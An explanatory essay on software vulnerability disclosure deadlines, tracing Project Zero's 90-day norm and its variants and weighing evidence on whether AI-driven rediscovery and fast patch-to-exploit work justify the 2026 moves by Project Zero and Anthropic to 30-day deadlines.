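# Should AI shorten or lengthen the 90-day deadline for disclosing software vulnerabilities?

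## What is a disclosure deadline, and how did 90 days become the norm?

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to do something the software's owner did not permit, such as reading private files or taking over a phone. People often find such flaws in software that somebody else makes. Most of them then follow a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder privately reports the flaw to the vendor (the company that makes or ships the software) so that the vendor can fix it before anyone publishes the details. Many open-source programs have no company behind them, so the report goes to a maintainer, an often unpaid person who looks after the project.

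A disclosure deadline is the longest that someone who finds a software flaw will wait, after reporting it privately to the vendor, before publishing it, whether or not a fix exists. The usual deadline is 90 days, largely because Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, settled on it in 2014 and others copied it. It has never been universal. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a body at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between finders and vendors, allows 45 days, and Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports from researchers, allows 120. The deadline is in dispute again because AI has made flaws much quicker to find and exploit. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* in November 2026 that Project Zero would cut its deadline to 60 days in 2027 and 30 in 2028.

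### The life of a reported flaw

On 20 November 2025, Project Zero reported a flaw in Samsung's image codecs, the code a phone uses to unpack picture files. The report began an embargo, during which the finder (Project Zero) and the vendor (Samsung) kept the details private. According to CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a vendor first checks that the flaw is real and ranks it against the other reports in its queue, then writes and tests a fix. Samsung released its fix, or patch, on 6 January 2026, 47 days after the report. Both dates come from Project Zero's public list of its reports.

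A patch protects a device only once it is installed, and the time between its release and installation is called the patch gap. Even people who try to measure it often fail. Project Zero, for example, does not know when the first Samsung phone received this fix. It does know for another flaw, which Samsung fixed on 7 October 2025. The first phone on record with that fix, an S24 Ultra, had it on 28 October, three weeks later.

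Attackers can compare the software before and after a patch to find the flaw it fixed, a technique called patch diffing, and then attack users who have not updated. Some finders therefore wait for a while after the patch is released before publishing anything, so that users have time to install it. This wait is called the patch adoption period, or soak time. Project Zero's was 30 days, so the details of the Samsung flaw were due to be published on 5 February 2026, day 77. Had Samsung neither released nor promised a fix, Project Zero would have published them on day 90, 18 February.

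In open-source software, the corrected code is often public before users can download a new version. Schoen (2022), writing for Project Zero, measured the delays for 75 flaws in Chrome, Firefox and WebKit, the engine inside Apple's browser. On average, the fix was public 8.8 days after the report, and users could get a release containing it 37.3 days after that. For WebKit, the second wait averaged 61 days.

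### Secrecy and pressure

A deadline is meant to serve two conflicting aims. Secrecy protects users until a fix exists, because publication reveals the flaw to people who could not have found it themselves. Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* argues from ten years of the company's experience that exploitation becomes much more likely once details are public, and it accepts publication before a fix only where attacks are already under way.

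But the threat of publication makes vendors fix flaws. While only the finder and the vendor know about a flaw, the vendor loses little by delaying, and the users at risk don't know to complain. Google complained in *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) that some vendors invoked "responsible" disclosure to put off fixes, sometimes for years. It proposed 60 days as a reasonable upper bound for critical flaws in widely deployed software.

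How much weight each aim deserves depends on rediscovery, meaning whether a second party independently finds the same flaw. A long embargo is harmless if nobody else ever finds it, but if attackers are likely to find it or already have it, every extra week leaves users in danger without their knowing. Attackers are not bound by an embargo because, as CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* points out, they are not party to the agreement. Project Zero (2019), in answers about its policy updated in July 2025, conceded that it cannot tell for sure when an attacker already had a flaw it reports, but it knows this happens regularly enough to matter.

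The threat also works only if the finder sometimes carries it out. By its own count, Project Zero published 60 of 1,927 flaws while users had no patch, between February 2015 and July 2025. The team argues that this barely helps attackers. A typical report covers only one flaw in an exploit chain, the series of flaws that a complete attack needs, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have found a flaw of their own. Patches also tend to follow soon after a missed deadline. The argument is reasonable as long as turning a report into an attack takes a lot of work.

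### From 45 days to 90

Fixed deadlines are older than Project Zero. Hernan (2000), in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, told a security mailing list that from 9 October 2000 CERT/CC would publish every flaw 45 days after it was reported, whether or not a patch existed. It could publish earlier if a flaw was under attack, or later if fixing it required a change to an established standard. CERT/CC still uses the 45-day limit, and explains in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that 45 days is already hard for a large vendor and that a shorter limit would not realistically help. One reason it gives for publishing at all is that people who find flaws and see no responsible route to publication tend to publish on their own to pressure the vendor into acting.

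For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors choose when flaws were disclosed. According to Project Zero, many fixes took over six months and some never came. In 2013, Google made an exception for the most urgent cases, setting a seven-day limit for critical flaws that attackers were already using on real targets. Google's reason, quoted in *New Google disclosure policy is quite good* (Rich, 2013), was that more computers are compromised each day such a flaw stays secret and unpatched.

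*Announcing Project Zero* (Evans, 2014) introduced Google's new team in July 2014 and promised to work with vendors to get fixes to users "in a reasonable time", but gave no number. In practice the team used 90 days, and in February 2015 Google extended the rule to all its researchers (Google, 2015). They would publish a flaw after 90 days, or sooner if the vendor released a fix. Google called this a middle-of-the-road choice. CERT/CC's deadline was 45 days, Yahoo's was 90 and the Zero Day Initiative's was 120. Google judged 90 days "reasonably calibrated for the current state of the industry" but offered no calculation showing that it minimized harm to users. The deadline was also longer than the 60 days Google had proposed for critical flaws in 2010.

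The same post gave early results. Vendors had fixed 154 of the flaws Project Zero reported, 85 per cent of them within 90 days. Among the 73 fixed flaws that Project Zero had filed since 1 October 2014, the share was 95 per cent. The second figure overstates how well the deadline worked, because little more than four months had passed since October and the slowest fixes could not yet be counted.

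Google also added a grace period for vendors that were close to releasing a patch. Threatpost's *Google Adds Grace Period to Disclosure Policy* recounts that Google had recently published a Microsoft flaw rather than wait the two more days Microsoft reportedly needed to ship the patch. Under the new policy, a vendor could get an extension only if it told Google before the deadline that a patch was due on a specific day within the 14 days after it. Deadlines that fell on a weekend or a US public holiday moved to the next working day.

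Google then invited other researchers to use its policy word for word, and some did. The security firm modzero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2019) repeats the key sentences almost exactly, replacing American holidays with Swiss and German ones. By 2021, much of the security community treated Project Zero's rules as an unofficial standard, according to The Record's *Google's Project Zero updates vulnerability disclosure rules to add patch cushion* (2021). Academic research adopted the number too. The 2025 call for papers of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) reproduces, accepts a window of 45 to 90 days as consistent with authors' ethical duties. The call links to CERT/CC for the 45-day figure and Project Zero for the 90-day one.

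### The 2020 trial and the "90+30" rule

By 2019 vendors were meeting the deadline for 97.7 per cent of Project Zero's reports, and the team turned to problems that faster fixes had not solved. Willis (2020) described vendors "papering over the cracks" by blocking only the attack in the report and leaving its cause in place, so that attackers could revive their exploits with small changes. A deadline that rewarded only speed might make this worse. Fixes also did not help users until they installed them. Under the old rule, if a vendor fixed a flaw on day 20, Project Zero could publish the details at about the same time, when hardly anyone had updated.

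In 2020, Project Zero therefore tried publishing on day 90 regardless of when the vendor fixed the flaw, unless both agreed to publish earlier. A vendor that finished its patch on day 20 would have 70 days to examine the underlying cause and get the patch onto users' machines, while one that finished on day 85 would have five. The set date also ended arguments about when a flaw counted as fixed, which Project Zero researchers had judged differently from one another.

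The incentive did not work as the team had hoped. Willis (2021) reported no significant shift in how long vendors took to develop patches, and vendors still objected that details came out before most users had installed the fix. Willis attributed this to the rule not explicitly setting aside time for users to install patches. A simpler explanation may be that vendors with fixed monthly release schedules, such as Microsoft, cannot easily release a fix earlier even when they have more reason to.

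Schoen's later figures do not fit that verdict well. The average time to fix a Project Zero report fell from 67 days in 2019 to 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021, so the largest drop came in the year of the trial. Part of that drop came from a change in which vendors' software the team examined. If the 2020 reports had been divided among the main vendors in the same proportions as in 2019, the average would have been about 58 days. Microsoft's average rose slightly, from 85 to 87. Schoen warns that the samples are small, and that vendors may treat Project Zero's reports with unusual urgency because the team does publish. One year without a comparison group cannot show whether the trial rule had any effect.

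The 2021 rule, "90+30", separated the two periods. Vendors had 90 days to produce a fix. If they met the deadline, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the fix. If they missed it, Project Zero published at once. Vendors could still request the 14-day grace period, but any days they used were deducted from the 30. Flaws that attackers were already exploiting kept their separate seven-day deadline, but vendors could now request three days of grace, and if they released a fix within the seven days, Project Zero now waited the same 30 days before publishing the details.

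The table gives the day on which Project Zero would publish an ordinary flaw under each version of the rule.

| Day of the fix | Rule up to 2019 | 2020 trial | "90+30", from 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 20 | 90 | 50 |
| 47 | about 47 | 90 | 77 |
| 85 | about 85 | 90 | 115 |
| 100, with grace period | some time after 100 | 100 | 120 |
| No fix | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The second row of the table shows the Samsung flaw. Its users had 30 days to update before publication on day 77. Under the 2020 rule, they would have had 43 days, with publication on day 90. "90+30" therefore delays publication only when the fix takes more than 60 days, and brings it forward when the fix is faster. Since the average fix in 2020 took 54 days, a typical vendor gained little time, but its users were guaranteed 30 days to update, however late within the 90 days the fix arrived.

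Project Zero had considered shorter deadlines, but Willis thought that a jump to 60+30 would be "too abrupt and disruptive" and preferred to start from a level that most vendors could meet and then reduce it. The post suggested 84+28 for 2022, partly because multiples of seven keep deadlines off weekends. Project Zero did not make that change, although vendors missed only one deadline in 2021, and "90+30" was still in force in the summer of 2025. Willis also acknowledged that the extra month would make defenders wait longer for the published details they use to test patches, write rules that detect attacks and decide which updates to install first.

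### Naming the vendor within a week

On 29 July 2025, Project Zero added a step called Reporting Transparency to the start of its disclosure process, leaving the 90-day and 30-day periods unchanged. Within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, the team would publish the name of the vendor or project, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expired, but no technical details.

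Willis said the step was a response to the "upstream patch gap," a delay that comes before the ordinary patch gap. A phone, for example, contains chips and drivers from other companies. When a chip maker fixes a driver, users can't install the fix until the phone maker builds it into its own software and ships it. Project Zero had increasingly been working on such shared components, and it hoped that phone makers and others downstream would ask their suppliers about a report once they knew it existed.

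CERT/CC's advice on announcements of this kind is "Don't tease." In its experience, knowing that a particular feature of a product has a flaw is enough for a skilled person to find it. Willis answered that the notices contain nothing that would materially help such a search. How much a notice helps depends largely on how narrow its label is, since an entry such as "Image Codecs" covers much less code than "Android" does.

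The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, welcomed the added pressure on vendors but worried that notices with no indication of severity could cause needless panic. He also objected that Google is not neutral, since it gains when customers lose confidence in its competitors' products. The list that Project Zero updated on 3 November 2026 somewhat weakens that objection, because five of the six flaws then past their deadline and still without a fix were in Google's own Android and Pixel software. But Google still chooses which products its researchers examine. The list has been less useful for tracking fixes through to users, because the entry for the first device known to have received each fix is "Unknown" for about four in five of the fixed flaws.

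## How does AI change the risk of waiting and the risk of publishing?

The case for a long embargo depends on other people rarely finding the same vulnerability, and the case for publishing soon after a patch depends on attackers needing days or weeks to build a working attack. AI has weakened both assumptions, though it is hard to say by how much. The most alarming evidence is anecdotes from individual researchers and maintainers, and counts of attacks on real targets have changed much less than those stories suggest.

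### How often does somebody else find the same flaw?

One of the best-known pre-AI estimates of how often different people find the same flaw comes from RAND, an American research institute. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Timothy Bogart studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits for flaws unknown to vendors, and checked how many of the flaws other people had since found and made public. According to CyberScoop's *Zero-day study*, the share was 0.87 per cent after 90 days, 5.7 per cent after a year and 40 per cent after 14 years. On those figures, a 90-day embargo adds almost no risk for users. But Ablon cautioned that the method could not detect a government or criminal group that found the same flaw and kept it secret.

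*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted duplicate reports and got a higher figure. Two or more separate parties had reported 12.7 per cent of the more than 2,600 flaws in its records. The share ranged from 10.8 per cent for Chrome to 21.9 per cent for Android. For both products, more than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Some of that clustering is probably an artefact, since few people report a flaw that the vendor has already fixed.

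The 2026 accounts describe far more duplicate discovery than these rates would suggest. Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, wrote in May about a flaw in an online store that let anyone buy goods for free. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the vendor told Anand he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. Anand asked how many others had found it and stayed silent. His question is fair, but this is an anecdote about one flaw, and calculating a rate would also require a count of the flaws that only one person reported.

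The Linux kernel project has in effect given up on embargoes for flaws that researchers find with AI. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a kernel maintainer, as saying that the kernel's security list went from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day. He said most of the new reports were correct, and duplicates, which "never happened before", now arrived daily. In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, complained of "enormous duplication" in a message that Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* reproduces. According to Tom's Hardware, the project's documentation now warns that several researchers often find the same flaw with AI on the same day, so it tells them to treat such flaws as public and send them straight to the relevant maintainers.

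In another case, The Decoder reports, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw called Dirty Frag secret for five days so that they could prepare patches. Within hours, third parties who had independently found the same class of flaw published it. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

Tarreau and Torvalds are well placed to notice a change, but neither gives a duplicate rate to compare with the 12.7 per cent from 2017. Nobody appears to have repeated that count on reports from 2026. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026), a November paper that models the race between attackers and honest researchers, still uses estimates from before AI.

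Laboratory tests come closest to measuring how easily an attacker could use AI to rediscover a flaw. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten cheaper models could rediscover 95 flaws that their company's AI system had found in software such as OpenSSL and curl. The best model found 65 of the 95 in four attempts, and all ten together found 85. Three inexpensive models, sharing twelve attempts, found 70 for $66. An attacker would probably do worse, because the researchers told the models which files to examine and chose only flaws that an AI had already found. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) describes a harder but much smaller test on six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos model. Even when given the right file, the best of three other models found two of the flaws, and the worst found none.

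More people are looking for flaws, too. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) examined a decade of CVE records, the public catalogue entries that give each known flaw an identifier. From January to October 2026, the records credited 2.6 times as many finders as a year earlier, and 70 per cent of the credits went to people whom no earlier record had named. With more people searching, two of them should be more likely to find the same flaw. But the number of recorded flaws also more than doubled, and the supply shows no sign of running out. If flaws are that plentiful, two searchers may still find different ones.

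Duplicate reports from honest researchers are also only indirect evidence about attackers. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* notes that RAND attributed its low figure partly to the two groups looking for different flaws with different techniques. Wide use of the same few models may be narrowing that difference, but duplicate reports alone cannot show that it is.

### How long does it take to turn a patch into an attack?

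RAND's study also provides a rough baseline for how long it takes to build an exploit. The median time from finding a usable flaw to having a fully working exploit was 22 days, according to Infowarrior's *Rand*, a mailing-list copy of the study's main findings. The study did not measure how long it takes to build an exploit starting from a patch.

Anand did start from a patch. After the developers of React, a widely used web framework, released several security fixes, Anand used a language model to produce a working exploit for one of the flaws in 30 minutes. The Decoder notes that such work used to take experienced specialists days. This is again one person's account of one case. The exploit could only knock a service offline, which is often easier than taking control of it.

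*Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes what may have been a real attack. Anil Madhavapeddy, who maintains the web library cohttp, proposed a fix in public in August and, within about ten minutes, found probes for the same kind of flaw in a live website's logs. Madhavapeddy concluded that automated systems were watching public code for fixes. That is plausible, but attackers constantly scan the internet for this common type of flaw, and one server's logs cannot rule out coincidence.

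Madhavapeddy also found that an AI agent could discover related flaws from only a rough idea of what the private report was about. This makes CERT/CC's warning against hinting at unpublished flaws more important, although the hint in this case was more specific than the product names Project Zero announces.

Controlled demonstrations also suggest that AI can produce exploits very quickly. In one cited by Lbath and colleagues, Mythos Preview started from public patches and wrote exploits for browser engines within hours. In another, GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, developed attacks on six Firefox releases from information that was public when each came out. It is therefore reasonable to plan for very fast exploits, and Project Zero now treats the interval as zero. These demonstrations don't measure how often attackers actually work that fast, but three sets of records offer some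 evidence.

Lbath and colleagues used the list of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Among flaws listed within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay from record to listing was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026, with no trend. Between 24 and 30 per cent were on the list by the day of the record. Public exploit code appeared later in 2026, a median of five days after the record, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025.

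*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the median for a broader list, kept by the security company VulnCheck, fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. This median is much longer than CISA's because the list includes attacks on flaws that had been public for years. The fall could come from faster exploitation or from a surge of newly published flaws, which would give attackers more recent flaws to choose from. The number of flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication hardly changed, at about 200, and the share they exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9 to 23.4 per cent.

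The most quoted figure is the security firm Mandiant's average time from a patch to the first known attack, which was 63 days in 2018 and 2019, five days in 2023, and an estimated minus seven days in 2025. Lbath and colleagues point out that most of that fall came before AI systems were finding flaws in real software. A negative average means that many attacks began before there was a patch, so the figure is poor evidence of how quickly attackers learn from patches and better evidence that they sometimes know about a flaw before the vendor fixes it.

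The 2026 data do show some signs of faster attacks. Greig (2026) reports in The Record that Google's threat researchers counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, against 127 in all of 2025. The researchers attributed the growth mainly to rapid attacks on flaws that were already public, and thought attackers might be using AI to study patches and announcements. In one case, an AI agent had found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software. A group attacked it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week.

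### Do more flaws mean more attacks?

By 13 November 2026, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 recorded flaws for the year and 1,363 entries in its list of exploited flaws. The exploited share has stayed near 1.4 per cent, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Garrity's figures put it as high as 2.7 per cent in late 2023. Attackers do not seem to favour flaws found with AI. They had used 14 of the 1,061 that Garrity could identify, or 1.3 per cent.

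These figures are evidence against the idea that every published flaw now leads to an attack. But a steady share of a much larger total means more exploited flaws, so the figures do not show that the danger has stayed the same. The share is also hard to interpret, because the number of recorded flaws has grown partly because more organisations can issue identifiers. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, does not calculate such a ratio for this reason. The share also covers only flaws with a public record, so it does not measure how often attackers find a flaw that is still under embargo.

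Speed still matters for the few published flaws that attackers want. KIberblick cites the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that, where exploit code was public, 88 per cent of attacks began within 48 hours of its release.

### A simple model of the trade-off

A small calculation shows how these risks pull against each other. It is an illustration with invented fix times, not a forecast. Suppose that attackers find a secret flaw at a constant rate *h* per day, and that users are exposed from then until the vendor releases a fix on day *T*. If the flaw stays secret until the fix, the expected number of exposed days is

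*T* − (1 − e^(−*hT*))/*h*.

The term after the minus sign is the average number of safe days before attackers find the flaw or the fix arrives, whichever comes first. When *h* is small, the exposure is about *hT*²/2, so halving the time to a fix cuts it by about three-quarters. If the finder publishes on day *D*, before the fix, every day from then until the fix is exposed, and the total becomes *T* − (1 − e^(−*hD*))/*h*.

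The table compares two policies. Under a 90-day deadline, vendors fix every flaw on day 80. Under a 30-day deadline, they fix most flaws on day 28, but a share *q* still takes until day 80, and those flaws are public and unfixed for 50 days. The table gives the expected exposed days for one flaw and the value of *q* at which the two policies are equal.

| | *h* = 0.00016 (about 6% a year) | *h* = 0.0004 (about 14% a year) | *h* = 0.004 (about 77% a year) |
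|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, fixed on day 80 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 11.5 |
| Secret, fixed on day 28 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 1.5 |
| Public on day 30, fixed on day 80 | 50.1 | 50.2 | 51.7 |
| Break-even *q* | 0.9% | 2.2% | 20% |

The left-hand column uses RAND's yearly rate. The rate in the middle column is close to the share of duplicates that Herr and colleagues found, if one reads that share as a yearly chance. At the middle rate, the shorter deadline reduces exposure only if fewer than about 2 per cent of fixes are late. Each fix that arrives on day 28 saves about 1.1 exposed days, while each late one adds about 49, so 44 prompt fixes offset one late one. If attackers find flaws ten times faster, four prompt fixes are enough, and the shorter deadline still reduces exposure with almost 20 per cent of fixes late.

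Faster rediscovery therefore strengthens the case for a short deadline, but only if vendors speed up. If every fix still took 80 days, the 30-day deadline would leave users worse off at all three rediscovery rates. Even a quick vendor would have to speed up a lot. Lbath and colleagues found that Chrome took a median of 36 to 45 days to fix vulnerabilities reported by outsiders in 2026, so more than half of those fixes would have missed a 30-day deadline. Chrome was faster when the report named an AI system as the finder, with a median of 16 to 26 days. Maintainers with a backlog of unfixed vulnerabilities have less room to speed up.

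The break-even points depend heavily on how late the late fixes arrive. If the new deadline brought even those forward to day 45, it would break even with about 7 per cent of fixes arriving late at the middle rate and 66 per cent at the highest.

Counting every public day as fully exposed also overstates the risk of the short deadline, because attackers use few published flaws and some defenders can act on the published details before a patch exists. If a public day were only a tenth as dangerous as a day on which an attacker secretly had the flaw, the break-even at the middle rate would rise from about 2 per cent to about 20 per cent.

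The model also gives a flaw that exposes a minor setting the same weight as one that gives an attacker control of a whole machine, and it assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. But in the tests by Simecek and colleagues, every AI model found the same 21 of the 95 flaws, and all of them missed 11 others, even when given extra background on the code.

The most important thing the model leaves out is the patch gap, the time users remain exposed after a fix exists. Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch*, citing Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, reports that the median time organisations take to patch has risen from 32 days. If attackers can develop an attack from a patch within hours, a month's delay in installing it could expose users for far longer than the 1.3 days of secret exposure in the middle column, whichever deadline the finder uses.

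## Why are Project Zero and Anthropic moving to 30 days?

Project Zero and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, announced three days apart in November 2026 that they were shortening their deadlines. Both said the main reason was that AI has made it more likely that someone else will find a flaw while it is still secret. Project Zero allows almost no changes to its deadline, while Anthropic kept several ways to change its own. Both are counting on vendors to work faster when they have less time, but the evidence for that is mixed.

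### Project Zero's fixed date

On 13 November, Project Zero replaced "90+30" with a policy it calls "Full X". It will publish each flaw X days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. X is 90 now and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028.

The first step delays publication for vendors that fix flaws quickly. Under "90+30", a flaw fixed on day 20 became public on day 50, and now it stays private until day 90. But if a vendor takes 85 days, its users now get five days to update instead of 30. The later steps leave much less time. The Samsung flaw that took 47 days to fix would become public 13 days after the fix under Full 60, and 17 days before the fix under Full 30.

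Project Zero dropped the patch adoption period because it no longer believes that attackers wait for the published details. Silvanovich argues that AI lets attackers work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details for another month gives users "a false sense of secrecy". The post describes the assumption that no time passes between patch and exploit as a reasonable but imperfect model. The imperfection matters because a full report still saves work for attackers with less skill or poorer tools.

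Project Zero dropped the grace period mainly because it now reports so many flaws. It finds several a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Between 25 and 28 August 2026 it sent Apple 22 reports about image codecs alone, according to Project Zero's list, and Apple had fixed eight of them by 3 November. Project Zero has to decide on each request for extra days, and agreeing with the vendor on whether a flaw is fixed often takes several exchanges. Silvanovich expects this to get harder as vendors try other remedies, such as temporarily switching off the vulnerable code. With a fixed date, they don't have to agree before publication, and both sides can automate the schedule.

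Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 238 of 1,927 flaws during the 14-day grace period, by Project Zero's count. Under the new rule, all 238 would have become public before they were fixed. Apple and Microsoft accounted for 22 of the 34 such fixes that Schoen counted from 2019 to 2021, and Schoen suspected that Microsoft's monthly release day was part of the reason. Microsoft's regular releases come 28 or 35 days apart, so a 30-day window usually includes one release, but it includes none if a report arrives just after a release and the next is 35 days later.

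Severity does not affect the date either. Silvanovich argues that a flaw's severity changes how much damage an attacker can do with it, but not how likely an attacker is to find it. The argument has some merit, because a more severe flaw makes both a long secret wait and publication without a fix more dangerous, so severity alone does not show which is worse. But a vendor with too few engineers can use severity to decide what to fix first. Project Zero can ignore severity more safely than most finders because it reports only flaws with a substantial, demonstrated impact. Silvanovich accepts that vendors may treat weaker reports differently.

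A few exceptions remain. Project Zero will publish early if the vendor asks or if someone else has already published the details, and it keeps the seven-day limit for flaws already under attack. It may also delay publication to prevent very large-scale harm. Project Zero has made such exceptions five times in 12 years. The longest was 216 days, for Spectre and Meltdown, two design flaws in computer processors.

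### What vendors feared

Before announcing the policy, Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports. They worried most that cutting the deadline immediately would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their processes. Silvanovich agreed that secrecy still has some short-term benefit, so the deadline falls in steps.

Vendors also warned that a strict deadline could lead them to fix flaws reported by Project Zero before more severe ones reported by others. Project Zero acknowledged in 2025 that some vendors had prioritized its reports over those with no deadline. It expected the problem to fade as more researchers set deadlines, because vendors would then have to rank flaws by their impact and pay for enough staff to fix all the important ones. But unless vendors add staff or get more done with the staff they have, shortening the deadline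 for one finder's reports will delay fixes for flaws reported by everyone else.

The last worry was that vendors would give up on meeting the deadline. A fixed date makes this more likely in one respect, because a vendor that needs 35 days to fix a flaw and one that needs 100 both face publicity when their flaws are published on day 30. The slower vendor's users are still exposed for much longer.

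Silvanovich calls the schedule "challenging but realistic", but Project Zero's own list suggests it will be very challenging. By 3 November, 46 of Project Zero's 2026 reports were at least 90 days old. The table shows how many of those flaws would have become public without a fix under each deadline if vendors had worked at the same speed.

| Deadline | Fixed in time | Public without a fix |
|---|---|---|
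| 90 days | 37 | 9 |
| 60 days | 21 | 25 |
| 30 days | 15 | 31 |

Project Zero used to argue that publishing unfixed flaws did little harm, partly because such cases were so rare. Unless vendors start fixing flaws much faster, they will stop being rare in February 2027.

### Anthropic's adjustable deadline

Anthropic uses its models to look for flaws, mostly in open-source software. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, cuts Anthropic's disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest. The change applies to reports made from 1 January 2027. Once a patch is out, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 45 before publishing the full technical details. If a maintainer does not reply, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30.

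The announcement argues that the old norms assumed people wrote fixes at human speed and that different people rarely found the same flaw independently. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve. It gives no figure, although it has reported thousands of flaws and could probably calculate one.

The two policies differ most in how much judgement they allow. The table compares Project Zero's current rule with the one Anthropic will apply from January, as set out in its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

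| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 90 days, then 60, then 30 | 30 or 45 days |
| Severity | Ignored | Sets the deadline; Anthropic usually accepts the maintainer's rating |
| Time after a patch | None set aside | Usually 30 days before full details |
| Extensions | None | 14 days on request, if a fix is progressing |
| Already exploited | 7 days | 7 days, with up to 7 more |
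| Exceptions | Rare, to prevent harm on a very large scale | Software that is hard to update, changes to technical standards, unusually complex fixes |

Anthropic's flexibility inadvertently gives maintainers, the people under most pressure, a reason to play down severity, because rating a flaw as medium instead of high usually gains them 15 days.

Project Zero and Anthropic also disagree about whether to withhold details for a month after a patch. Anthropic does so to give downstream users, such as companies that build an open-source library into their own products, time to install the fix. Those users often need the time, but open-source fixes are also the easiest for attackers to study, because they can read the corrected code without having to reconstruct it from a finished program. If Project Zero is right that withholding details after a patch no longer protects anyone, this should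 be especially true of open-source software, which is most of what Anthropic reports on.

Anthropic has not kept strictly to its existing 90-day deadline. It disclosed in the announcement that an unspecified number of high- and critical-severity flaws had passed 90 days without being published, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. In *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, Zorz (2026) pointed out that these flaws had already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. Holding them back may well have protected users, but it also taught maintainers that 90 days can mean 120 or more. A deadline puts little pressure on maintainers who don't expect the finder to enforce it.

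By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws. That share should rise, because many reports were recent. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers, while outside security firms had independently checked the rest. The new deadlines exclude findings that no person has reviewed, and Zorz noted that Anthropic had not named a deadline for those. Depending on how many of the 3,225 a person reviewed, the 30- and 45-day limits might have covered only a minority of the reports Anthropic has sent so far.

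Early press coverage made both changes sound broader or newer than they are. Shepherd (2026), in *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, wrote that software vendors and open-source maintainers would soon have 30 days to patch, but this applies only to flaws that Project Zero or Anthropic reports. Zorz (2026), in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, led with the publication of unfixed bugs, which Project Zero has practised since 2014. Vendors now lose the grace period and the guaranteed month after a patch. Still, other finders copied Project Zero's 90-day deadline, and they may copy this rule too.

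### Do deadlines make vendors faster?

Project Zero's case rests partly on two unnamed vendors. Over seven years, one became 40 per cent faster at responding to flaws in the same product. The other doubled how often it released security updates, a change Project Zero attributes directly to its policy. The faster responses are harder to attribute to the deadline, because much else can change at a software company in seven years.

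The average fix times are of limited help. Schoen's average fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021, but seems to have risen again since. The 37 fixed flaws on Project Zero's list for June to December 2025 took 81 days on average, or about 70 without three in Google's own software that took around 200 each. The deadline was 90 days throughout, so its length cannot explain either the fall or the rise. Changes in which software the team targeted probably explain part of both.

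Fixes then seemed to speed up in 2026, before anyone had shortened a deadline. Vendors fixed 15 of the 46 older reports from that year within 30 days, compared with three of 38 from late 2025. But eight of those 15 fixes were in the Linux kernel and FreeType, a font-drawing library, and neither project was on the 2025 list. Samsung's phone division, which was on both lists, slowed from an average of 49 days to 69, and Adobe slowed from 42 to 48.

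The timing of the 2026 fixes is better evidence for deadlines. Vendors finished 15 within 30 days, only seven between days 31 and 69, and another 15 between days 70 and 90. The last group seems to come from vendors that use all the time they are given, and they might fix bugs sooner under a shorter deadline. But the evidence is weaker than the count of 15 suggests, because vendors shipped those fixes in only eight releases, and slow testing could produce the same pattern.

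*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) estimated that publicly disclosing a flaw makes the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. But when the blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted the study's raw data on flaws from 2001 to 2003, the publicly disclosed ones went unpatched for longer. Both results can be right if finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first, because a simple comparison would then make secrecy seem to speed up patching more than it does.

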